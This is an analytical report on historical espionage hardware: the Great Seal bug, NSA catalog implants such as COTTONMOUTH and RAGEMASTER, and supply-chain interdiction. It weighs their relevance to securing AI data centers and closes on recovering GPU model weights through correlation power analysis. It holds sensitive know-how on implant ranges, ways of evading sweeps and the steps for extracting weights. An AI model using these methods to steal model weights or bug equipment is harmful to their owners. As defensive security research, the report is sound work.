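COTTONMOUTH was meant for networks with an *air gap*, meaning no connection to the internet. Once someone had installed the device, an operator could use its radio to load hostile software onto a computer and take data out. The first model cost about $20,000 per unit in batches of 50.

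The radio did not always reach outside the building. COTTONMOUTH-III could link over a short range to another such device or to a longer-range relay inside the same equipment. COTTONMOUTH-II was designed to depend on such a relay. In these designs, one hidden device collected the data and another sent it farther, as the chimney antenna may have done in Moscow.

IRONCHEF is closer to the data center case because it targeted a server, a model from HP's ProLiant line. The NSA would intercept the server in transit and install spy software and a hardware implant with a two-way radio. If the owner later removed the software, an operator at a listening post could connect through the implant, find out why the software was gone, and reinstall it. So the operation needed custody of the machine and a receiver within range, as the Soviets had for the typewriters.

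DEITYBOUNCE and GINSU also reinstalled spy software. The diagram in the GINSU entry includes a transmitter and receiver, but the DEITYBOUNCE entry does not mention a radio. DEITYBOUNCE targeted Dell servers, and during interdiction, someone without technical skills could install it with a USB drive. The NSA could also install it remotely.

FIREWALK sat on a network connection that could carry a gigabit (a billion bits) per second, 50 million times the rate of the Gunman typewriter bug. The implant could filter the traffic before sending it out by radio, presumably because the radio could not carry all of it. The typewriter bug's radio was faster than the typist, but in a modern network the radio is probably slower than the connection it taps. The entry doesn't give the radio link's speed, so we can't tell from it how fast such an implant was in practice.

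Some entries required even less hardware. SOMBERKNAVE was software that used a computer's own unused Wi-Fi to reach the internet through any suitable access point in range. It needed no added transmitter, though someone still had to get the software onto the machine. The catalog also includes retro-reflectors, which work only when someone outside aims a radio beam at them.

### The eight-mile claim

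In January 2014 *The New York Times* reported how the NSA reached computers that were not online. According to *The Christian Science Monitor*'s summary, USB plugs such as COTTONMOUTH-I could send stolen data to hidden relay stations up to eight miles away. Related devices were small circuit boards that someone inserted into a computer at the factory or secretly on site. The *Times* also reported that the United States had put spy software on about 100,000 computers worldwide, but that figure is not a count of radio implants.

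The catalog's COTTONMOUTH pages do not give a range. Its entry for NIGHTSTAND, a tool for attacking computers over Wi-Fi, gives eight miles for attacks with external amplifiers and antennas under ideal conditions. Someone may have attached that figure to the wrong product. But the *Times* had done a lot of its own reporting, so it may have had another source.

The claim is doubtful for the plug on its own. In free space, moving a receiver from 10 meters to eight miles away weakens the signal by about 62 dB, to less than a millionth of its power, and any walls would weaken it further. A large antenna with a clear view could make up for some of that loss, especially at a low data rate. A more natural reading is that eight miles was the range of a stronger relay near the target, in which case the spy still needed a second device close by.

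### Interdiction

The 2010 NSA article describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to targets around the world and redirected them to a secret location. TAO employees installed "beacon implants" there, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. The article calls such operations some of TAO's most productive, but it is internal publicity written by a manager in charge of the work, so some enthusiasm is to be expected.

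The NSA tampered with one batch of devices bound for Syria's state telecommunications company, which was going to use them in its internet backbone. Several months later, a beacon "called back" to the agency's hidden infrastructure. The NSA then found that the country's mobile phone network used the same backbone. The agency was soon collecting records of who had called whom and where they were, and could also access the content of some calls.

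*Der Spiegel* described the same method for ordinary computer orders. According to Computerworld's *NSA intercepts computer deliveries to plant spyware*, TAO could divert a delivery to one of its workshops, called "load stations", and add malware or hardware there. NSA documents in The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) suggest that clandestine agents in the field may have done some of this work. The Soviets had probably relied on their own customs service, which could only intercept equipment entering their own country. The NSA could tamper with shipments to other countries, with help from what the article calls Intelligence Community partners.

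The Syrian operation needed custody of the equipment but apparently no listening post. The beacon was inside an internet backbone, so it presumably contacted its operators over the internet. This is much more convenient than radio, because the spy can be on another continent and the target's own network carries the data at whatever speed it allows. COTTONMOUTH and FIREWALK were for networks where an air gap or a firewall blocked this route. Their users needed radio, so they had to put a receiver or a relay within range.

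## What did operations that beamed radio at the target need?

Three decades before they bugged the typewriters, the Soviets hid a listening device in the carved Great Seal. It had no power supply or transmitter, so it worked only when someone outside aimed a radio beam at it. Averell Harriman, the US ambassador, accepted the carving in August 1945, and it hung in the ambassador's residence for seven years.

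### A cavity that reflected speech

The device was a copper cylinder 24 millimeters across and 19 millimeters long (Reuvers and Simons, *The Great Seal Bug*, 2015). It had a silver-plated interior and an antenna rod about 23 centimeters long. A very thin membrane closed one end, and a flat disc sat just behind it.

A metal cavity resonates at a particular radio frequency, much as a bottle sounds one note when someone blows across its neck. The FBI's laboratory concluded that this one worked between 1,650 and 1,800 MHz. The membrane and the disc formed a capacitor, which helped to set the frequency. Speech in the room made the membrane vibrate, which changed the gap between it and the disc and moved the cavity slightly in and out of tune with the beam. The strength of the reflection therefore varied with the speaker's voice, as in an AM radio signal, and a receiver could turn it back into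 speech.

The reflection came back at the same frequency as the beam, so the Soviet receiver had to pick up a faint echo while a powerful transmitter was running on that frequency. Some writers had argued that the cavity tripled the frequency, which would have let the Soviets filter out their own transmitter, but the FBI's 1952 report rules this out. Reuvers and Simons can only suggest how the Soviets separated the echo from the beam, perhaps with directional antennas and a circuit that subtracted the beam.

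The Soviets also needed the ambassador to accept the gift and hang it where people talked. His library was a good place, since George Marshall, the secretary of state, used it as an office during a conference in 1947. Finally, someone had to operate the transmitter and receiver nearby. The CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* puts the transmitter in a parked car, and the NSA's museum page *Cold War* (2021) puts it in a van. Reuvers and Simons think a building is more realistic, because a vehicle would have attracted attention over seven years and the residence was in a dense part of Moscow.

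### Why the sweeps found nothing

In 1951 a British radio operator monitoring Soviet air force traffic heard the voice of the British air attaché. An engineer named Don Bailey came from London to investigate. He found no bug, probably because the Soviets knew about the visit and had turned the beam off. But he reported that there had been strong radio signals while the device was working, and the British began to suspect some kind of resonator.

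An American officer then overheard a conversation that seemed to come from the ambassador's library. Two State Department technicians searched the house and found nothing. Further inspections in 1952, after Soviet workers had refurbished the building, also found nothing. According to Atlas Obscura, George Kennan, the new ambassador, later wrote that the walls had looked so innocent that perhaps "our methods of detection were out of date".

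With the beam off, the bug gave out no radio signal for a sweep to detect. So that the Soviets would leave the beam on, one of the technicians, Joseph Bezjian, sent his equipment ahead in September 1952 and posed as a house guest for three days. Kennan dictated an unclassified text to give the Soviets something to listen to, while Bezjian walked around with a receiver that picked up a wide range of radio frequencies. The signal seemed to come from the wall behind the seal. When he took the seal down, the signal stopped, and he realized that the bug was in the seal itself. He slept with it under his pillow that night so that nobody could steal it.

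The bug stayed hidden because it was hard to detect by radio and because nobody took the present apart. A search by hand could have found it years earlier, since the carving opened and the cylinder was inside.

### From a membrane to a transistor

The retro-reflectors in the NSA catalog belong to a family called ANGRYNEIGHBOR. These implants use a transistor in place of the membrane, so the reflection can carry an electrical signal as well as speech.

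The principle is simple enough to write down. Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecthernet*, give the share of an incoming wave that an antenna reflects as

Γ = (Z_load − Z_ant*) / (Z_load + Z_ant)

Z_ant is the antenna's impedance, meaning its opposition to alternating current, and Z_load is the impedance of whatever connects the antenna's two halves. The asterisk matters only for antennas that also store energy. If both impedances are 70 ohms, Γ is 0 and the antenna reflects nothing. If the load rises to 630 ohms, Γ is 560/700, or 0.8. The implant's transistor sits between the two halves of the antenna, and the voltage on the target's data wire switches it on and off, so the reflection changes with the data. Real implants never reach these values because the antenna is usually an improvised piece of cable shielding. Walls and furniture also reflect the beam, usually much more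 strongly than the implant does, so the receiver has to detect a small variation on top of a strong, steady signal.

RAGEMASTER was the version for screens. Schneier reprints the entry in *RAGEMASTER* (2014). The NSA hid the device in a VGA cable, the standard analog link between a computer and its monitor, typically inside the bulge that suppresses interference. It cost $30 and was operational. A VGA cable carries red, green and blue on separate wires, and RAGEMASTER tapped only the red one because the NSA had found that it gave the clearest picture. Black text on a white background would have come through well, since white contains full red and black contains none, but red text on white would have disappeared.

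LOUDAUTO, also $30, picked up speech at normal office volume from more than 20 feet away. SURLYSPAWN was for keyboards. The family also included a beacon called TAWDRYYARD, whose only purpose was to help operators locate a RAGEMASTER, presumably because they did not always know where in the building the cable had ended up. The RAGEMASTER entry gives no range, but operators could find the beacon "quite easily" within 50 feet of the radar.

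The retro-reflectors LOUDAUTO and TAWDRYYARD each used a battery, although people often describe such devices as needing none. Each had a small circuit that had to run continuously. TAWDRYYARD, a beacon, drew so little power that a coin cell would last for months or years. In RAGEMASTER, the video signal could drive the transistor, and its catalog entry does not mention a battery.

### The radar units

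The beam came from a portable radar. According to the NSA catalog, the older model, CTX4000, was near the end of its service life in 2008. The NSA and GCHQ were developing PHOTOANGLO to replace it:

| | CTX4000 | PHOTOANGLO (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1–2 GHz | 1–2 GHz, later 1–4 GHz |
| Bandwidth | Up to 45 MHz | Up to 450 MHz |
| Power | 2 watts, or up to 1 kilowatt with external amplifiers | 2 watts |

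According to the entry that Schneier reprinted in *PHOTOANGLO* (2014), PHOTOANGLO was to weigh less than ten pounds, fit into a slim briefcase and cost $40,000. The operator kept this equipment, so the target might find only the $30 part of the system.

The CTX4000's 45 MHz bandwidth would have been about enough to read a typical office monitor of its time. A monitor that shows 1,024 by 768 pixels 60 times a second draws about 47 million pixels a second, and a receiver needs a bandwidth on the order of 47 MHz to tell neighboring pixels apart. PHOTOANGLO's bandwidth, ten times as wide, could have handled larger screens.

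A computer called NIGHTWATCH turned the radar's output into a picture. It could average up to 65,536 frames, which by Kuhn's rule adds about 48 dB. Collecting that many frames at 60 a second would take 18 minutes, and the screen would have to show the same thing throughout. The operator could then send frames to analysts at NSA headquarters.

### VAGRANT, DROPMIRE and the embassies

The catalog gives VAGRANT and DROPMIRE as the two main uses of the CTX4000. *Close Access SIGADS*, a leaked NSA target list, defines both names in its glossary. The American Civil Liberties Union published a copy and dates the list to September 10, 2010. VAGRANT means "collection of computer screens". DROPMIRE means either passive collection of emanations with an antenna or collection from laser printers by "purely proximal access", with a note that this does not involve an implant.

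The list names 38 embassies and missions, including those of allies such as France, Italy, Japan and South Korea, according to a 2013 *Guardian* story carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Vietnam's mission to the United Nations in New York is marked VAGRANT, and its embassy in Washington is marked HIGHLANDS, the word for collection from implants. The NSA documents describe three operations at the European Union's delegation in Washington, which had about 90 staff. Two used implants and one used antennas, according to *The Guardian*'s story, as quoted in Mediaite's *New Guardian Revelations*.

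It seems likely that at least some of these operations used a beam, because the catalog lists VAGRANT as a main use of the radar and RAGEMASTER as an aid to VAGRANT, and VAGRANT appears next to real targets in the list. None of this shows directly that anyone aimed a beam at a particular embassy, and the list does not describe what any of the operations obtained.

The NSA was working in its own country, so it had the same advantage as the British in STOCKADE and the Soviets in Moscow.

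### Can a beam work without an implant?

A working circuit keeps switching its own transistors, which slightly changes how its wires reflect radio waves. In principle, a spy could beam radio at the circuit and pick up those changes in the reflection. If they revealed enough, the spy would need no access to the equipment, only a clear path to it.

The leaked documents suggest that the NSA did this. The CTX4000 was for DROPMIRE, and one definition of DROPMIRE excludes implants, so together they describe a beam aimed at an unmodified laser printer. The RAGEMASTER entry also describes the implant as making VAGRANT collection "easier", which implies that the NSA could sometimes read screens without it.

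However, the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Under the other definition, DROPMIRE is passive, and passive collection does not use a beam. A 2007 NSA document, which *The Guardian* published in part, describes DROPMIRE as "implanted on the Cryptofax at the EU embassy, DC". The Cryptofax is an encrypted fax machine. An image in the document shows badly distorted text with a few readable letters, so DROPMIRE did produce something, but this one case with a visible result apparently involved an implant. (The NSA may have used the name loosely, or the document may describe an earlier version.) And "easier" in the RAGEMASTER entry could mean easier than ordinary listening, since VGA cables leak a signal anyway.

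The Soviets also beamed microwaves at the US embassy in Moscow for years, but the purpose of this "Moscow Signal" is still disputed. No publicly known operation clearly obtained data by beaming radio at unaltered equipment. The documents make it plausible that the NSA tried this, and perhaps that it succeeded.

### What researchers have reproduced

The catalog gives few performance figures, but researchers have since built and measured their own retro-reflectors. Michael Ossmann showed in 2014 that an inexpensive software-controlled radio and a simple reflector could read the keystrokes of an older type of keyboard. *A Feasibility Study of Radio-frequency Retroreflector Attack* (Wakabayashi, Maruyama and colleagues, 2018) tested how far and how fast the method worked with about $5,000 of equipment. The reflector was a single transistor in a coaxial cable, and the cable's shielding served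 as the antenna.

| Work | Signal | Rate on the wire | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakabayashi and colleagues | Test pattern | 2 million bits per second | 10 m |
| Wakabayashi and colleagues | Test pattern | 10 million bits per second | 1 m |
| Wakabayashi and colleagues | USB keyboard | 1.5 million bits per second | 1.5 m |
| Granier and colleagues | Ethernet network cable | 100 million bits per second | 3 m |

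Reception dropped off sharply with distance. The receiver got 29 of 31 bits right at 10 meters, but there was no usable signal at 11 meters. With the keyboard, the team read 96 of 97 characters at 1.5 meters and none at 2 meters. They had to search for the right frequency by hand at each distance, and they describe finding good conditions as very difficult. It would be harder for a spy across the street from an office, who cannot see or move the cable.

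Granier and Sarrazin (2026) describe reading a VGA cable from a few meters away in *Radio-Frequency Retroreflector Attacks*. As with RAGEMASTER, they recovered only the color that the implant tapped.

The Ethernet result is more important for computer networks. Granier and colleagues put two diodes and two resistors into a network cable and recovered the addresses and contents of packets traveling in one direction. The rate was 100 megabits per second, five million times the Gunman typewriter bug's 20 bits per second. The office test used a beam of only 20 milliwatts with an unobstructed path.

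The experiment's recorder filled its memory in about two milliseconds, which is enough for 25 kilobytes of traffic at full speed. A better recorder would fix this, but errors are a more serious problem. The paper describes recovery at 3 meters as near-complete, but it gives the error rate as below one bit in ten. If one bit in ten were wrong and the errors fell at random, more than half of all bytes would contain an error. In a packet that the paper prints as a success, about one bit in a hundred was wrong.

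Unlike a covert sender, a reflector cannot correct or resend anything. It copies the traffic on the wire only once, so the spy has to rely on whatever redundancy the traffic already has. If the owner encrypts the traffic before it crosses the wire, the spy gets only ciphertext.

One version of the implant uses spare wires in the cable as its antenna. To work on newer equipment, it forces a gigabit connection down to 100 megabits, and software at either end of the cable can detect the drop in speed.

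### Why the range is short

An ordinary transmitter's signal makes one trip to the spy. A reflected signal makes two, and it weakens on both. The radar equation, which Granier and colleagues use to estimate range in open space, is

P_r = P_t × G² × λ² × σ / ((4π)³ × R⁴)

P_r is the power that returns to the spy, and P_t is the power of the beam. G is the gain of the antennas (how strongly they concentrate the signal), λ is the wavelength, and σ measures how well the implant reflects. R is the distance, and the returned power falls with its fourth power. Doubling the distance therefore requires 16 times the beam power for the same return. Increasing the distance tenfold weakens the returned signal by 40 dB, compared with 20 dB for a bug that sends its own signal.

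Applied to the Ethernet experiment, with everything but the power unchanged, the equation gives these ranges:

| Beam power | Range |
|---|---|
| 20 milliwatts, as in the experiment | 3 m |
| 2 watts, as from the CTX4000 alone | About 9.5 m |
| 1 kilowatt, as from the CTX4000 with amplifiers | About 45 m |

Transmitting with 50,000 times the power extends the range only 15-fold. A reflected signal also crosses any wall twice, so the 20 centimeters of concrete block that weakened an ordinary signal by 7 dB would weaken a reflected one by 14 dB, which cuts the range by more than half. Antenna gain helps both on the way out and on the way back, so 10 dB more gain roughly triples the range.

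A stronger beam also worsens the problem the Great Seal receiver had. The receiver sits beside the transmitter, and a powerful enough beam overwhelms it, so it can't detect the echo. The spy then has to isolate the receiver or cancel out the beam at the receiver.

The range also depends on how much information the signal carries. Speech needs a bandwidth of about 3,000 hertz, but Granier and colleagues needed 125 MHz for Ethernet. A receiver picks up less noise over a narrower band, and here the difference is about 46 dB. By the same equation, that difference alone would extend the range 14 times. This helps explain how a bug from 1945 could work from outside the building, while a laboratory in 2026 read a network cable from 3 meters.

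### The beam as evidence

The CIA paid a Dutch laboratory to develop bugs like the one in the Great Seal from 1954, but by 1965 it had lost interest in passive bugs, largely because they needed so much radio power. By 2008 the NSA evidently thought some of them were worth having. These bugs are tiny and cheap, and when the beam is off they emit nothing for a radio sweep to detect. But the spy has to stay within range with a transmitter that anyone can detect.

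The defender has an easier measurement than the spy, because a receiver inside the target building would pick up the beam itself, while the spy must work with the small part that comes back. The beam would be far stronger at that receiver than the echo is at the spy's. A strong, steady signal that nobody can account for is reason enough to search, even if the defender has not found the implant and does not understand it. A directional antenna can then show where the signal comes from.

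In Moscow, other people could also hear the conversations, because the bug reflected the radio signal in all directions, not just toward the Soviets. That was how the British and the Americans first learned something was wrong.

The spy's best protection is to choose when to switch the beam on. A team that checks for beams twice a year will probably miss it, as most of the teams in Moscow did. A receiver that runs all the time is much harder to avoid, although it has to distinguish the beam from the signals of mobile phones and other legitimate transmitters that now crowd the band between 1 and 2 GHz.

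## How do the known operations compare, condition by condition?

The table below compares ten operations and two American tests. "Host" means the attacker was the government of the country where the target was located. Products from the NSA catalog appear only if another document connects them to a real target.

| Case | Nearest known receiver | Implant | Illumination | Conductive path | How the spy got access | Who controlled the surroundings | Time undetected | Approximate data rate | Kind of source |
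|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell test, New York, 1940s | About 80 feet | No | No | No | Test on own side | Own side | Test | Under 50 bits/s | Declassified history |
| CIA test, 1951 | Quarter of a mile down the line | No | No | Signal line | Test on own side | Own side | Test | Under 50 bits/s | Declassified history |
| Great Seal, Moscow, 1945–52 | Nearby building or vehicle | Yes | Yes | No | Gift | Host | 7 years | Speech, about 3,000 Hz | Declassified reports |
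| ENGULF, London, 1956 | On the telephone line, distance not known | Altered telephone | No | Telephone line | Staged repair | Host | Not known | Part of one wheel setting a day | Memoir |
| STOCKADE, London, 1960–63 | On the cable, distance not known | No | No | Telegraph cable | State-run network | Host | About 3 years | About 50 bits/s | Memoir |
| Western embassies' cipher machines, Moscow | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Host | Not known | Not known | Historical research |
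| Hospital antenna, Japan, 1962 | About 100 feet | None found | Not known | None found | Government-controlled hospital | Not known | Not known | Not known | Declassified history |
| French teleprinters, Moscow, 1976–83 | Not known | Yes | Not known | Not known | Not known | Host | About 6 years | Not known | Press report |
| Gunman typewriters, 1976–84 | Beside or inside the embassy | Yes | No | No | Probably Soviet customs | Host | Almost 8 years | 20 bits/s | Declassified history |
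| Screens at foreign missions, US, 2010 | Not known | At 10 of 12 sites | Probable | Not known | Not known | Host | Not known | Up to 45 MHz of video | Leaked list and catalog |
| EU fax, Washington, 2007 | Not known | Yes | Possible | Not known | Not known | Host | Not known | Not known | Leaked document |
| Syrian internet backbone, about 2010 | Anywhere on the internet | Yes | No | Target's own internet link | Diverted shipment | Target | Several months at least | Not known | Leaked internal article |

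### Most spies needed two conditions

STOCKADE is the only operation that clearly relied on just one condition. The French embassy's cable carried the plaintext out of the building, so the British needed neither an implant nor a listener nearby. In the other well-documented operations, the spies relied on at least two conditions.

These conditions occur together partly out of necessity. An implant can collect data, but the data still has to get out by radio to a nearby receiver, along a wire, or with a person who carries it. A beam needs a transmitter and receiver within range. Because the operation depends on both conditions, the defender can stop it by removing either one.

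The NSA's 2010 list of close-access targets fits the same pattern. The copy that the ACLU published has 50 entries, covering 25 embassies, missions and other offices:

| What the NSA collected | Entries |
|---|---|
| Data from implants | 19 |
| Computer screens | 12 |
| Copies of hard drives | 12 |
| Data from implants on local networks | 2 |
| Data from telephone switches | 2 |
| Magnetic emanations | 2 |
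| Emanations picked up by an antenna, or laser printer output | 1 |

The list also records implants at ten of the 12 sites where the NSA read screens. It doesn't show whether those implants helped read the screens, though the RAGEMASTER implant existed for that purpose. The two entries for magnetic emanations probably also required someone to get inside or very close, because in the American tests the magnetic fields around relays disappeared within about 30 feet.

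### What the host state could do

In eight of the ten operations the attacker was the host. The Japanese case may be a ninth, but nobody has shown who hid the antenna.

An embassy depends on its host country for almost everything it gets from outside. A communications officer at the US embassy in Moscow told Maneki that the embassy relied on the Soviets for water, electricity and heat, which they sometimes shut off. Construction workers were a more serious problem. The only way to be sure a building had no bugs was to take it apart, and the NSA lecturer pointed out that local workers would then have to put it back together. According to the State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security*, the department assigned a detail of Seabees, the US Navy's construction troops, in the 1960s to look for bugs and to stop Soviet-bloc workmen from installing more.

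The inspectors had good reason to worry about the workmen. More than 40 microphones turned up in the Moscow embassy in 1964, along with a large metal grid in the cement of the ceiling above the State Department's communications area. A wire led away from the grid, but the NSA article does not explain what the grid was for. Whoever put it there must have had access to the ceiling during building work. The Americans began a new Moscow embassy building in 1979 and eventually rejected it because it was full of bugs.

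The Americans did much the same to the Soviets. The Brush Pass' *Unearthed File Reveals Huge Cold War-Era U.S. Bugging Operation Against Soviets* describes a Soviet-era file that shows American bugs in Soviet properties across the United States, including in a building's foundation, ceiling panels, security cameras and car dashboards. The press has also reported that US agencies dug tunnels under Soviet diplomatic buildings in Washington and San Francisco.

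A host also has less to fear, because the local police are on its side. It can even target the people who search for its bugs. According to Maneki, the Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who searched for bugs.

### Embassies are a skewed sample

Nearly all the targets in the table were embassies or other foreign missions, and an embassy is always in someone else's country. Anyone who studies embassies will therefore find the host state behind most operations, even if host control isn't necessary.

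The 2010 list has the same flaw. All 50 entries are in Washington or New York, because they come under a heading for domestic collection. The published copy also has a heading for overseas collection, but no entries under it. But a 2012 classification guide published by The Intercept describes an NSA program, TAREX, that ran secret close-access operations "worldwide". TAREX staff worked within CIA, FBI and Defense Intelligence Agency operations, and their tasks included helping with supply-chain access and hardware implants.

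Some spies have gained access without working for the host country. In 1958 the CIA worked with the host country's own security service to bug the Russian embassy in The Hague. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and the Dutch service hid a passive bug in furniture that the embassy had ordered. In the Syrian case, the NSA got access to the equipment before it arrived.

The clearest counterexample is from Washington. In 1999 American agents caught a Russian, Stanislav Gusev, recording from several parking spots near the State Department. The Christian Science Monitor's *There'll always be flies on the wall* places the bug in a wall molding on the building's seventh floor. A foreign service had therefore bugged a US government headquarters even though the US controlled both the building and the streets around it. The service still needed someone to sit outside with a receiver, which is how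 the Americans caught Gusev. The Los Angeles Times' *The Spying Game Returns With an Old-Fashioned Bug* compares the device to the Great Seal bug and the microphones of 1964.

Host control made operations easier and safer and let them run for years, but it was not essential. This matters for AI because a data center in its owner's home country is in a position more like the State Department's than an embassy's, though one abroad would be closer to an embassy's.

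### The target set the speed

The data rates in the table vary enormously, mostly because the targets handled data at such different speeds. The Egyptian clerk set his wheels once a day, while an office monitor in 2008 drew tens of millions of pixels a second. Better equipment could have reduced the spies' errors, but it couldn't have collected more data than the target was handling.

Only the later equipment shows signs that the channels were the bottleneck, with spies having more data than they could send. RAGEMASTER took one color out of three, and FIREWALK could filter network traffic before sending it.

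Later implants could also hold far more data than the typewriter bug, which held 32 bits. The processor module in COTTONMOUTH-I, the USB plug in the NSA catalog, had 96 megabytes of working memory, or 24 million times as much. An implant like that can collect data quickly and send it later. The catalog also includes CROSSBEAM, a module that sent data over the ordinary mobile phone network, so a spy needed phone coverage at the target but no listening post nearby. One of its options was GPRS, an early mobile internet service that typically carried tens of thousands of bits per second.

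So a hidden channel can carry more than 20 or 50 bits per second, but a spy might not be able to use its full capacity without being noticed. The Soviets gave up some of the typewriter text to make the bug harder to find. A spy in a data center would face the same tradeoff, however fast the computers there are.

The largest thefts probably didn't need a hidden channel. Twelve entries on the 2010 list are for copying hard drives. A 250-gigabyte drive, an ordinary size for an office computer at the time, holds over 400 times as much data as a generous estimate of what the Soviets could have collected from all 16 typewriters. The list does not show how the NSA made the copies, but its glossary has a separate term for "customs opportunities" that do not involve hard drives, which suggests that some of the copying happened as computers passed through customs.

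Most of the stolen information was also useful in fragments. A reader can fill gaps in a text, and even part of a cipher setting greatly narrows the search for the rest. The six wheels of an M-209 have 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions. If a microphone revealed the settings of the first three, only 21 × 19 × 17 = 6,783 of the roughly 101 million starting positions would remain. The operations therefore show that spies could often manage with poor reception, but not that anyone could copy a long file accurately this way.

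### What the public record leaves out

We know roughly how long the Great Seal bug, the French teleprinter bugs and the typewriter bugs lasted because somebody eventually found them. We have no end date for operations that nobody found, so the six to eight years in the table could be well below the real average for Soviet implants. They could also be above it if services tend to keep quiet about bugs they find quickly.

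Searchers also tend to look for what they have found before. According to Maneki, the Americans believed until the Gunman discovery that the Soviets had spied on their embassy only with room microphones. Many people at the NSA expected any new bug to be in cipher equipment, but the Gunman bug was in a typewriter.

Passive operations leave even less evidence behind. In 1954 the Soviets published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters already produced less interference. The NSA article treats this as a clue that the Soviets understood emanations early, but the limits do not prove that they were reading anyone's messages.

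Secrecy also limits the public record. Boak's NSA lectures, *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1973), came out in part in 2008 and more fully in 2015, 42 years after the NSA issued them. With the same delay, an account written today would appear in 2068. The agency has also withheld most of the text under three headings in its TEMPEST article, "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies". The NSA catalog calls illumination "RF flooding", so the "Flooding" section may well be about radio beams.

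The leaks have gaps too. According to a *Guardian* passage quoted by the Atlantic Council, the NSA's targets included Turkey, "sensitive Middle Eastern countries" and traditional adversaries. Turkey, the Middle Eastern countries, Russia and China do not appear in the 50 published entries. The glossary at the end of the ACLU copy defines 14 terms for ways of collecting data, but the entries use only seven. One of the unused terms is OCEAN, an optical system for reading computer screens.

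The sources are also biased toward successes. Wright had a reason to write about his, and he was unlikely to give a chapter of his memoir to an operation that produced only noise. The NSA catalog advertised the products it described.

### Which conclusions hold up

One good case is enough to show that something is possible, even if other cases are missing. The Soviets hid working transmitters in an embassy's typewriters for almost eight years despite inspections, and a foreign service bugged the State Department. The point about data rates is also fairly safe, because it depends on how fast typists and teleprinters work, not on which operations became public.

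The claim that spies need two conditions is safe for implants and beams, for the logical reasons given above. It is much weaker for passive collection, because operations that need only one condition, like STOCKADE, are the most likely to be missing from the table.

Any conclusion about frequency drawn from the table is doubtful. The table can't show what share of operations needed the host's help, how long a typical implant lasts, or whether implants are more common than passive listening. No public case proves that beams work against unmodified equipment, but that doesn't show that they fail. The most recent operations in the table date from about 2010, so they are a poor guide to what the leading services can do now.

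## Can weights be read from the stray emissions of GPUs?

The operations described so far collected text, speech, screen images or network traffic. A spy who wants an AI model could try to collect emissions from *graphics processing units* (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A GPU's calculations use the model's weights, and the current it draws depends slightly on the numbers it handles, so its emissions carry some information about the weights. Collecting them would require no implant and leave no evidence.

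No public record shows a spy reading weights from a GPU's emissions, so the evidence comes from laboratories. Researchers have recovered thousands of weights with a probe almost touching a small chip (the near field). From a meter away (the far field), they have detected a few weights, under assumptions that strongly favor the attacker. Nobody has published an attack that recovers every layer of a realistic trained model.

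### The design leaks farther than the weights

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which performs one kind of calculation. The number, types and sizes of the layers make up its *architecture*. A spy can infer the architecture just from which kinds of calculation the GPU does and how long each takes.

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, did this with a magnetic sensor close to the GPU. Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, did it from several meters away, using the radio wave given off by the clock signal of the GPU's memory. The wave's strength changes as the GPU reads and writes data, and each type of layer uses the memory in its own pattern. On an Nvidia RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card, the wave was at about 1,700 MHz. The hardware varies this frequency slightly to limit interference, so the team had to undo the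 variation and filter the result before they could pick out the layers in a recording from 2 meters away, behind an office wall.

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 6 meters. On five consumer GPUs, its system identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated their settings with 94.0% accuracy. The paper suggests that someone could carry the receiver down an office corridor in a backpack.

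This fits RAND's view that a model's design is harder to keep secret than its weights. Knowing the architecture also helps a thief steal the weights, because the known methods for reading them require it. But these tests involved one consumer card at a time, while a frontier model runs on many GPUs together.

Two models with the same architecture but different weights access memory in nearly the same pattern. To tell them apart, a spy has to detect the much smaller differences in emissions that come from the values of the weights.

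### How correlation power analysis works

The standard method, *correlation power analysis*, comes from cryptography, where researchers used it to extract keys from devices such as smart cards. It works just as well on radio emissions as on power consumption.

A layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total:

new total = old total + weight × input

The chip stores the new total in place of the old one, so some bits flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Each flip takes a little current. On average, the more bits flip, the stronger the emission. The attacker uses this as follows:

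1. Run the model on many known inputs and record the emission each time. Each recording is a *trace*.
2. Guess a value for one weight.
3. For each input, calculate how many bits would flip if the guess were right. This is the predicted emission.
4. Measure how closely the predictions match the traces, using the correlation coefficient. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated numbers give about 0.
5. Repeat this for every possible value, keep the one with the highest correlation, and move on to the next weight.

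Each new total adds only one unknown weight, so the attacker can recover the weights one at a time. Guessing a hundred 16-bit weights at once would be infeasible.

Take a toy weight that is 1, 3, 5 or 7, and suppose the old total is 0. The number of flips is then the number of 1s in the product when written in binary. If the secret weight is 3 and the input is 5, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so four bits flip. The emission values in this table are invented, with some noise:

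| Input | Measured emission | Predicted flips for 1 | for 3 | for 5 | for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 19 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 42 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.39 | −0.44 |

The guess of 3 clearly wins. (A guess of 6 would do equally well, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. Later totals, which also depend on this weight, can usually settle such ties.)

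Five traces are enough here because nothing else is happening on the chip. On a real GPU, thousands of other calculations run at the same moment, and even the correct guess may have a correlation of only 0.001. Wrong guesses also correlate a little by chance, typically by about 1/√n with n traces. With a million traces that is also 0.001, so the correct guess does not stand out. Among tens of thousands of wrong guesses, the highest chance correlation will be about four times the typical level, so the attacker would need around 16 million traces. Distance and noise reduce the correct guess's correlation, and each halving quadruples the number of traces needed.

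### Ten days with a probe beside the chip

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) were the first to recover weights from a GPU's physical emissions. They attacked the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, small Nvidia boards for products such as drones and smart cameras. They removed the heatsink, cooled the board with a fan, and placed a probe between the capacitors next to the chip.

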